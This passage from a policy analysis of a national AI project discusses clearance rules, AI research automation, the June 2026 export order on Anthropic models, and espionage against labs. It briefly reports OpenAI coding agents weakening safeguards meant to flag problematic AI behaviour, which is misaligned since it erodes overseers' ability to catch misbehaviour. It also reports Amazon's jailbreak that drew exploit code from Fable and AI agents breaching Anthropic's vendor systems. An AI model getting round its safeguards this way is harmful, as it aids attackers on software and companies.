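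A ban on publishing would probably put off academics more than lab employees. Frontier labs already keep their most important methods secret, as Aschenbrenner notes, so their staff have largely accepted not being able to publish them. Classification goes further, because people with clearances promise to protect the secrets for life. A researcher who left the project could not describe the work in a job interview, and the restrictions Aschenbrenner expects might also prevent them from taking the job.

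Some researchers would object to working for the military at all. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract lapse. Only about a dozen people resigned, which suggests that a national project might lose fewer people to moral objections than the number of signatures implies. However, most of the signatories had nothing to do with Maven and could protest without changing jobs, whereas everyone on a project that sought military dominance would be working towards it.

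### Waivers and fast naturalisation

The executive branch sets the citizenship rule, so it can make exceptions, and Groves relied on foreign nationals throughout the war. The government can also grant foreign nationals citizenship. One provision of immigration law lets people who have made extraordinary contributions to national security become citizens without the usual years of residence, but it covers no more than five people a year. From 2009, the armed forces recruited about 10,000 non-citizens with medical or language skills and offered them quick citizenship. The Pentagon stopped taking new recruits into that program in 2016 because it was worried about the vetting. Congress could create a similar program for AI researchers, but it would face the same conflict between speed and careful vetting.

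Citizenship would solve only part of the problem. A new citizen with parents in Shanghai would still have to satisfy the clearance guideline on foreign influence. That person would also have lost Chinese nationality and would need a visa to visit their parents. Some researchers would refuse citizenship for that reason, so offering it could make more people eligible but leave many of them unwilling to accept.

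For work that is sensitive but not classified, Just Security proposes avoiding the citizenship question by adapting technology control plans for AI labs. Companies in other industries have used these plans for decades to manage which export-controlled information their foreign employees can access. The plans would not help anyone whose job required access to Top Secret information.

### Whether a few people matter most

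Waivers are more practical if the project needs only a few exceptional people. In the illustrative calculation, each researcher has a 37.8 percent chance of joining. If the project needs five particular people and each decides independently, the chance of getting all five is less than 1 percent, and still only about 10 percent if the government waives the citizenship rule. If any one of the five would be enough, the chance of getting at least one is about 91 percent even with the rule in place.

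Much depends on whether leading researchers can replace one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all built models near the frontier with different teams, which suggests that no five people are indispensable to the field. But within a single lab, a few people may understand parts of the system that nobody else does, and a government that took over the lab would need them. It could negotiate with each of them and arrange individual clearance exceptions, which would be far easier to defend in Congress for five people than for 400. Groves did much the same for Oppenheimer.

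### Patriotism and the pull of the work

The Harrises expect many of the best researchers to accept a remote, heavily guarded site because, they write, many see work on superintelligence as "a calling rather than a job" and would not want to be left behind. This is a guess, though it is based on a lot of contact with lab employees. The motive they describe is also ambition more than patriotism. Researchers who want to be where the most important work happens will join a national project only if it leads the field, and will stay where they are if private labs are ahead or close behind.

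If the government took the advanced chips and left researchers no other way to do frontier work in the United States, more of them would probably join the project. But some would join resentfully, and project leaders worried about insider threats might not want them.

Patriotism could still bring in some people. Most of the Chinese-origin scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Fear of a rival could also persuade people to accept restrictions, as it did during the war. The Harrises cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports to stop them travelling abroad, so researchers in China may face restrictions too. Those restrictions would do little to help an American project recruit, since it would compete for staff mainly with American companies.

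### Whether AI could replace the missing researchers

Since 2024 the argument from automation has become much stronger. If AI systems can do most of the research, a project that loses half its candidates may not need them. Aschenbrenner assumed in a footnote that AI would have mostly automated lab employees' work by the time superintelligence arrived.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much its own AI agents can do. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent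 at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that the improvement may partly reflect better delegation, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what the agents were worth to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them. At that rate, the 378 people in the illustrative calculation would do the work of 630, which happens to be the same gain as waiving the citizenship rule.

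But the project's rivals would have agents too. If agents multiply everyone's work by a similar amount, a project with 378 people would still be just as far behind a company with 1,000. Automation would make up for the shortage only if progress came to depend more on chips than on people, and if the project had more chips than anyone else. The project might have the most chips if it pooled the computing power of all the American labs.

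Some evidence suggests that the first condition is getting closer. Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, so better measurement may not come soon.

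For now, people matter most where the work calls for judgment. OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". A project that lost its best researchers today would therefore lose research judgment, which agents are worst at replacing.

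That could change quickly, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. A project that began in 2028 might need far fewer people than one that began now. But Aschenbrenner wants the government to start a couple of years before the critical moment, so that it has time to secure and merge the labs. If the government took his advice, it would have to recruit while people were still hard to replace.

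Agents also need supervision. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. By its count, work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, more in absolute terms than any other research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. A company can hire or reassign people to supervise agents, but a secret project would first have to clear each newcomer. At eight months per clearance, they would arrive long after the agents had started to cause trouble.

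## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

No modern AI lab has yet worked under security clearance rules. The closest test of excluding people from a frontier lab's work came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two newest models for 18 days. It was a poor test, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign and switched the models off for everybody, and because the government lifted the order before researchers had much time to leave over it.

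### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable went on general release with strong safeguards against that use. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who would use it to defend computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models. The testing was voluntary, and the order gave the government no way to stop a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times report.

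At 5.21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026, from a Bloomberg report). A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply. That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

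Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so on paper a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

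On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

### Deemed exports

Under US export regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. For example, a Texas chipmaker that showed a controlled design to an Indian engineer on its staff would be exporting it to India. Defence contractors, aerospace firms and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

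Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations' definition of "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents as well as citizens. A rumour spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher at Anthropic, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* pointed out that Karpathy has a green card and was therefore exempt. Green-card holders cannot get a full security clearance, so a classified project would shut out more of the same workforce than this order did.

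Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. He cited two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

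The order also stretched the meaning of releasing technology. A customer who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls. The government could reply that access is almost as good as the technology itself, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed. The deemed-export rule does not cover software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

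Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives raised similar doubts in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). By then, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had asked a federal court to throw out the order.

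Most of these legal doubts concern customers, and they are weaker for the people who build the models. An employee who works directly with the weights is handling the technology itself, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign person such access probably is a release. A court could decide that Legion's Canadian staff may use Fable and still let the government keep foreign researchers away from the weights. The government would still have to show that the weights were a controlled item, and the Trump administration has set aside the Biden-era rule that would have put them on the control list. But a national AI project would be far more concerned with researchers than with customers, and the government's legal position on researchers looks fairly strong.

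### Who at Anthropic lost access

Anthropic said in its statement that the order applied to its own "foreign national Anthropic employees", and Just Security reports that the company stopped them from using the models. The exemption in Lutnick's second letter confirms that the order covered them, since they would not otherwise have needed one. Foreign employees without green cards lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. In practice, this also kept them from developing the models, because a researcher cannot test or retrain a model without using it.

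It is not clear how many people the order affected, because Anthropic has not published a count. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals, and that if the government applied the same rule to every lab, it might become illegal to develop frontier models at all. That goes too far, since citizens and permanent residents could have continued. Anthropic also has not said whether its American staff kept using the models internally, so we cannot compare those who lost access with those who did not.

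Other labs feared they would be next. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at all US labs from frontier models, and that industry objections had kept the idea out of the June executive order. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), it also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff in a message that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. If the report is right, some officials wanted to exclude foreign researchers before anyone complained about Fable.

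### The government's reasons and what Anthropic agreed to

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, prompted him to act. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards, that made the model identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

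Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one said that the administration had asked the company to pause the release and failed to persuade it, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Another said in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Semafor reported a further worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

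Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a minor problem. The company found in later tests that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But if it is correct, Chinese intelligence could have found those flaws with a Chinese model, and barring foreigners from Fable did little to keep the flaws secret. The government may have been more worried about what the next jailbreak would expose.

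None of the stated reasons for the order concerned what a foreign researcher at Anthropic might do, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Officials used export law because it was available, and that law distinguishes people by nationality. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export law was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments just when they should have been using the models for cyber defence.

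To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The company made four commitments to the government as well:

- It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
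- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with other labs on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Nothing on this list is about who works at Anthropic. The company did not promise to vet its foreign employees or move them to other work, and Lutnick restored their access to Mythos before he restored the public's access to Fable. It seems unlikely that he saw the foreign employees as the main danger.

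The government can impose such restrictions again. Lutnick wrote in his second letter that he could revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a member of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has since vowed to use export controls on AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

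### What the order cost

The order most visibly affected customers. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though they could switch to the company's older models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that cyber defenders in allied countries also lost access. The European Commission had only recently gained it. There is no public estimate of the revenue or working time that Anthropic and its customers lost.

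The evidence about staff mostly shows confusion. NDTV, summarising a New York Times report, says managers gave employees several different explanations, and employees still did not understand the order nearly a week later. One asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" The workers it quotes were worried about clients and the company's survival, and none mentioned leaving the country.

The dispute also took up the time of safety staff. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic sent Nicholas Carlini, a senior security researcher, to Washington with the head of safeguards and the leader of the team that tests models for risks. Some of their usual work presumably waited, but Anthropic has not reported any delay to its research, and outsiders cannot measure one.

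Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China, according to Fortune (2026). No documented case exists of a researcher returning because of the order, but this is weak evidence against his prediction, because few people could find a new job and move to another country in 18 days. The best counts of AI researchers also stop in 2025, before the order. If the order did harm, it may have been by discouraging students and engineers abroad from applying to American labs, which would take a year or more to show up in the figures.

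### Vetting people by risk

On 8 July, a week after Fable became available again, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed an alternative in Just Security. They want labs to adapt the technology control plans that other industries use for foreign employees. Companies in those industries log who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that no file contains, so Khawam and Schnabel would have labs record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.

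The lab would vet people according to how much harm they could do. For most employees, it would check only immigration status and government watch lists. It would look more closely at people who use unreleased models or test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons. The few who could copy raw model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something like a clearance investigation, and the checks would continue after they were hired.

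For the middle group, Khawam and Schnabel borrow a test from arms export rules. The test is whether someone has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their citizens. Nationality alone would not disqualify anyone.

This test does not handle pressure on relatives in China well. A lab that applied it strictly would rule out almost every Chinese researcher who phones home, which would be close to a ban on Chinese nationals, while a lab that applied it loosely would approve people whom Beijing could easily pressure. Someone who has not spoken to their parents for years would also pass, but might still give in if the parents were in danger.

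The threat may also come long after the investigation. Repeated checks would catch it only if the employee's behaviour changed or the employee reported it. People who expect to lose their access for reporting a threat have reason to keep quiet. To learn of threats, a lab would probably have to promise employees that reporting one would not end their careers.

The proposal is stronger at limiting what a coerced employee could steal. If only a dozen people can copy the weights, a lab can realistically learn about their families, watch their access closely and require a second person to approve every transfer. Those measures would protect the weights even if the vetting missed something. They would protect algorithmic secrets much less, because many researchers who had passed only the lighter checks would still know them.

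Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign employees, so their plan, like the June order, could miss green-card holders and naturalised citizens with family in China. A lab could avoid this by applying the strictest checks to everyone who can copy the weights, whatever their citizenship.

Nationality would still matter under Khawam and Schnabel's approach. Some roles would need a deemed-export licence, and the exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover Chinese nationals. The lab would have to apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decided. The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals technical data about weapons, so labs would probably have to keep them off some biological, chemical and nuclear tests. This exclusion would still be much narrower than the one in the June order.

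Labs may also have trouble doing the vetting themselves. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic order already lists help with personnel vetting among the support that agencies may offer AI companies.

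That would make the checks easier for labs but harder for employees to challenge, since they could lose access over evidence they never saw. Scientists who remember the China Initiative might not trust such a system. C4ISRNET (2026) reported that the Pentagon's plan to use AI to check the professors it funds for ties to China has already raised that fear among academics. David Cattler, who ran the US clearance agency until September 2025, said automated tools should help human analysts judge context and intent. But human analysts take longer, so careful vetting would bring back some of the delay labs want to avoid.

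### How a permanent project would differ

Anthropic's foreign employees kept their jobs in June and could still use the company's older models. They also had reason to expect a short ban, because an official told Axios on the first day that it might last only a few weeks. On a permanent classified project, people without clearances would have no prospect of returning to the main work and would have to decide whether to stay in the field. The June episode is therefore weak evidence of how many would eventually leave the field.

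Anthropic also had a lot of outside help. More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, a customer sued, and members of Congress demanded answers. Most of this pressure came from people who had lost access to a product or feared they would. A classified project would have no customers to complain on behalf of its excluded researchers, and few outsiders would know whom it had turned away, so a mistaken exclusion could last much longer.

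The June order was harsher in one respect than clearance rules would be. Anthropic received 90 minutes' notice and a letter that did not explain the specific concern, whereas applicants for clearances know the criteria in advance and can appeal. Some of the confusion in June came from this haste, which a government could avoid by planning a project carefully.

A better test would be a ban that covered every American lab and lasted at least a year, while citizens kept their access. The effect of losing foreign researchers would then show in the labs' work, and the researchers would have time to move. The administration has since written a framework for releasing advanced models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Foreign researchers deciding whether to take a job at an American lab cannot know how the government will treat them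 next time.

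## Espionage against AI companies and whether a state project could keep secrets

Clearance rules and guarded sites drive researchers away from a project, and governments accept that loss to keep secrets from rivals. A government might want to hide an AI project's existence, its training methods or its model weights. Anyone with satellite photographs might spot the site. Methods leak when researchers talk, write things down or change jobs, so a rival can sometimes learn them by hiring one of them. Stealing the weights requires copying very large files from protected computers, usually with help from someone who has access. A government would therefore probably find it easiest to protect the weights and hardest to hide the project's existence.

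### Hiding the project

The largest AI data centres need a gigawatt of electricity or more, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Their substations, power lines and rows of cooling equipment show up in satellite photographs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the capacity of American sites from such photographs and from public permits. Heat can also show how hard a site is working. In 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15.

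A frontier training site holds hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's supply. If the US government took a large share, other customers would get their chips late and investors would ask why. Buyers can sometimes hide smaller orders. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), for example, describes charges that four people conspired to export Nvidia chips to China illegally. A national project would need far more chips than smugglers usually move, so its orders would be harder to hide.

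The spending would also be hard to hide. In its peak years, the Manhattan Project took half a percent of US economic output. That share is now about $150 billion a year, more than the entire US intelligence budget for 2024, which was about $106 billion.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans had a bomb project because they had stopped publishing. That clue would be weaker today, since frontier labs already keep their best methods secret. But if several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months and would not name a new employer, recruiters and journalists would notice.

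Governments have hidden large programmes before. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft from 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988. It kept the secret partly by flying the planes at night from a remote base in Nevada. A data centre is harder to hide because it stays in one place and gives off heat all day.

A government would have a better chance of hiding what a site was for. Companies are building large data centres all over the United States, and a photograph shows how much power a building can use but not who is training what inside. A project that rented space in several commercial data centres would be much harder to identify than a new compound in the desert. Even then, an accident could reveal it. Fortune (2026) reported that details of Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in a publicly accessible database before the company had announced it.

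### Keeping the methods secret

Algorithmic secrets are harder to contain than model weights, partly because researchers carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), finds that they are also in code, documents and messages, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The report lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain them and proposes five levels of protection. The first two mostly extend what well-run companies already do. The third adds formal classification, separated networks and checks for disloyal staff. The top two are for secrets that a highly capable state wants, and may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare and might need government support.

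Brass-Gershovich and colleagues centre their scheme on compartmentalisation, as General Groves did at the Manhattan Project. But compartmentalisation would do little to limit what a researcher could leak if, like Klaus Fuchs, they needed to know the whole secret to do their job.

According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and Google engineer, on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he took described the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. They contained useful knowledge about how to build and run such machines, but not a finished model.

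A project can also lose its lead in methods without being spied on. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, and kept the training method and the model's full reasoning secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and published a paper on R1's training. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI suggested DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's answers. A state project could prevent that kind of copying by releasing nothing, but it could not stop good researchers elsewhere from having the same idea, especially once they knew that it worked.

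### Security levels for model weights

RAND (2024) introduced the scale most people now use to describe how well a lab protects its model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them current staff at frontier AI companies. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

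| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
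| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND focused on model weights partly because a lab has a realistic chance of guarding them. The files are terabytes in size, so a lab can watch for large transfers. It can also give most employees an interface that lets them use a model without copying it. Stealing the weights would also save a thief more than stealing anything else. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND estimated in 2024 that someone with a copy could run it for less than a cent per word. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

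In AI Frontiers in April 2025, Tschirhart and Stockton described what SL5 would require of a national project. It would need purpose-built data centres as well as the guards and isolated computers of today's most sensitive sites. Staff would have to check where every component came from, because a rival might tamper with the hardware before it arrived. They would also have to stop spies from working out a model's design from the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

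Tschirhart and Stockton do not estimate what this would cost. They mainly argue that some of the defences do not exist yet, so money alone would not buy them. Sella Nevo of RAND told them there was no reliable way to know that nobody could extract an online model's weights. Cryptographers have spent decades testing whether users can recover a secret key from a system they are allowed to use, while AI developers have only begun to ask the equivalent question about model weights. A project that kept its model offline would avoid the problem, but it could not sell the model or let many people use it.

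SL5 is still a goal in 2026. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 requirements and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take longest to prepare. Labs do not publish the level they have reached. Anthropic said in 2025 that the protections it had just introduced were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company, which suggests a level near SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expected labs to move weights into data centres but said that researchers sometimes still kept them on their laptops.

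### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a small recording device plugged into a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed research, products and dealings with governments. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and is due to go on trial on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

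TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it found no sign that anyone improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. It is less clear what the recorder picked up, because OpenAI's security team could not read its encrypted memory card. The device had apparently been in the room for a few days, and conversations there could have revealed plans or methods. There is no public evidence that anyone outside the company received a recording.

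Prosecutors pointed to Alfozan's Saudi connections. They said the Saudi government had booked the family flights to Riyadh, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay any bail in full. But on 24 November Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now". The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

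The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had already cited the arrest in October as a reason Trump's Super Intelligence Force mattered. The case is not yet strong evidence of foreign spying, but it does show how cheap it can be to try to eavesdrop on a lab, since the device was a circuit board that sells for $13.99. A classified site would ban personal electronics from its meeting rooms, which would at least make this method riskier.

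### The intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, announced on 26 October that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. It was taking part in an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic says they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

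The agents could access some business contact details and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting. Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post, thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

Both companies have reasons to describe the episode in their own favour. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, so it benefits from an alarming result. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security risk and spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before trying its suppliers' products. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. An unnamed Trump administration official was still worried,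 and told the Post that if such a young company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

The result is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's weights but less so about its methods. Researchers discuss their work in meetings and on Slack, so a spy who could read their Slack messages might learn a good deal without opening the source code. Salary and job-offer records would help a rival decide whom to recruit and how much to offer.

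In an earlier incident, in April, a small group of outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced its plan to share it with selected organisations. The Sociable reported that they got in through a vendor with poor access controls and did not use the model for hacking. They could use the model but did not have a copy of its weights, which would have given them much more.

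### Labs that hire spies

The labs have begun to recruit from the agencies that would presumably guard a state project. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its staff. OpenAI has divided parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the superintelligence team works. Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

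These changes reduce the difference between a company and a state laboratory. Some of the personnel problems critics associate with a national project are therefore appearing without one, although company staff can still change employers and discuss their work more freely than people with clearances can.

### The government's own record

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret files on American surveillance. Investigators for the House intelligence committee later said he had taken about 1.5 million documents, a figure his defenders dispute. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's former chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency then began monitoring trusted staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve the most sensitive actions.

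Three years later, a CIA programmer named Joshua Schulte copied a large part of the agency's collection of hacking tools and sent it to WikiLeaks. The CIA could estimate only that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Its internal review found that the unit had put building new tools ahead of securing them, and that staff had shared administrator passwords. The CIA learned of the theft in March 2017, about a year after it happened, because WikiLeaks published the material. According to the review, the agency might still not have known if Schulte had secretly given the material to a foreign state instead. The upper estimate is larger than the files of many AI models, which suggests that a government might not notice the theft of a model's weights.

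The breach at the Office of Personnel Management may be the most relevant to AI researchers, though it did not involve a classified system. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Many of the files listed applicants' relatives, debts and foreign contacts. A national AI project would collect the same information on every researcher it tried to clear. If China stole those files, it would know which researchers had relatives it could pressure.

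Snowden and Schulte were both US citizens with clearances. Foreign intelligence services also try to recruit such people. The Justice Department has charged two Chinese nationals over alleged attempts to recruit US service members.

About four million people have been eligible for classified information in recent years, but very few of them leak on this scale. The public also hears about the failures and seldom about secrets that were kept. Britain hid its wartime codebreaking from Germany and from its own public until the 1970s, although thousands of people worked on it. But the Soviet Union knew about it during the war because its spy John Cairncross had worked at the codebreaking centre.

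### The case for state protection

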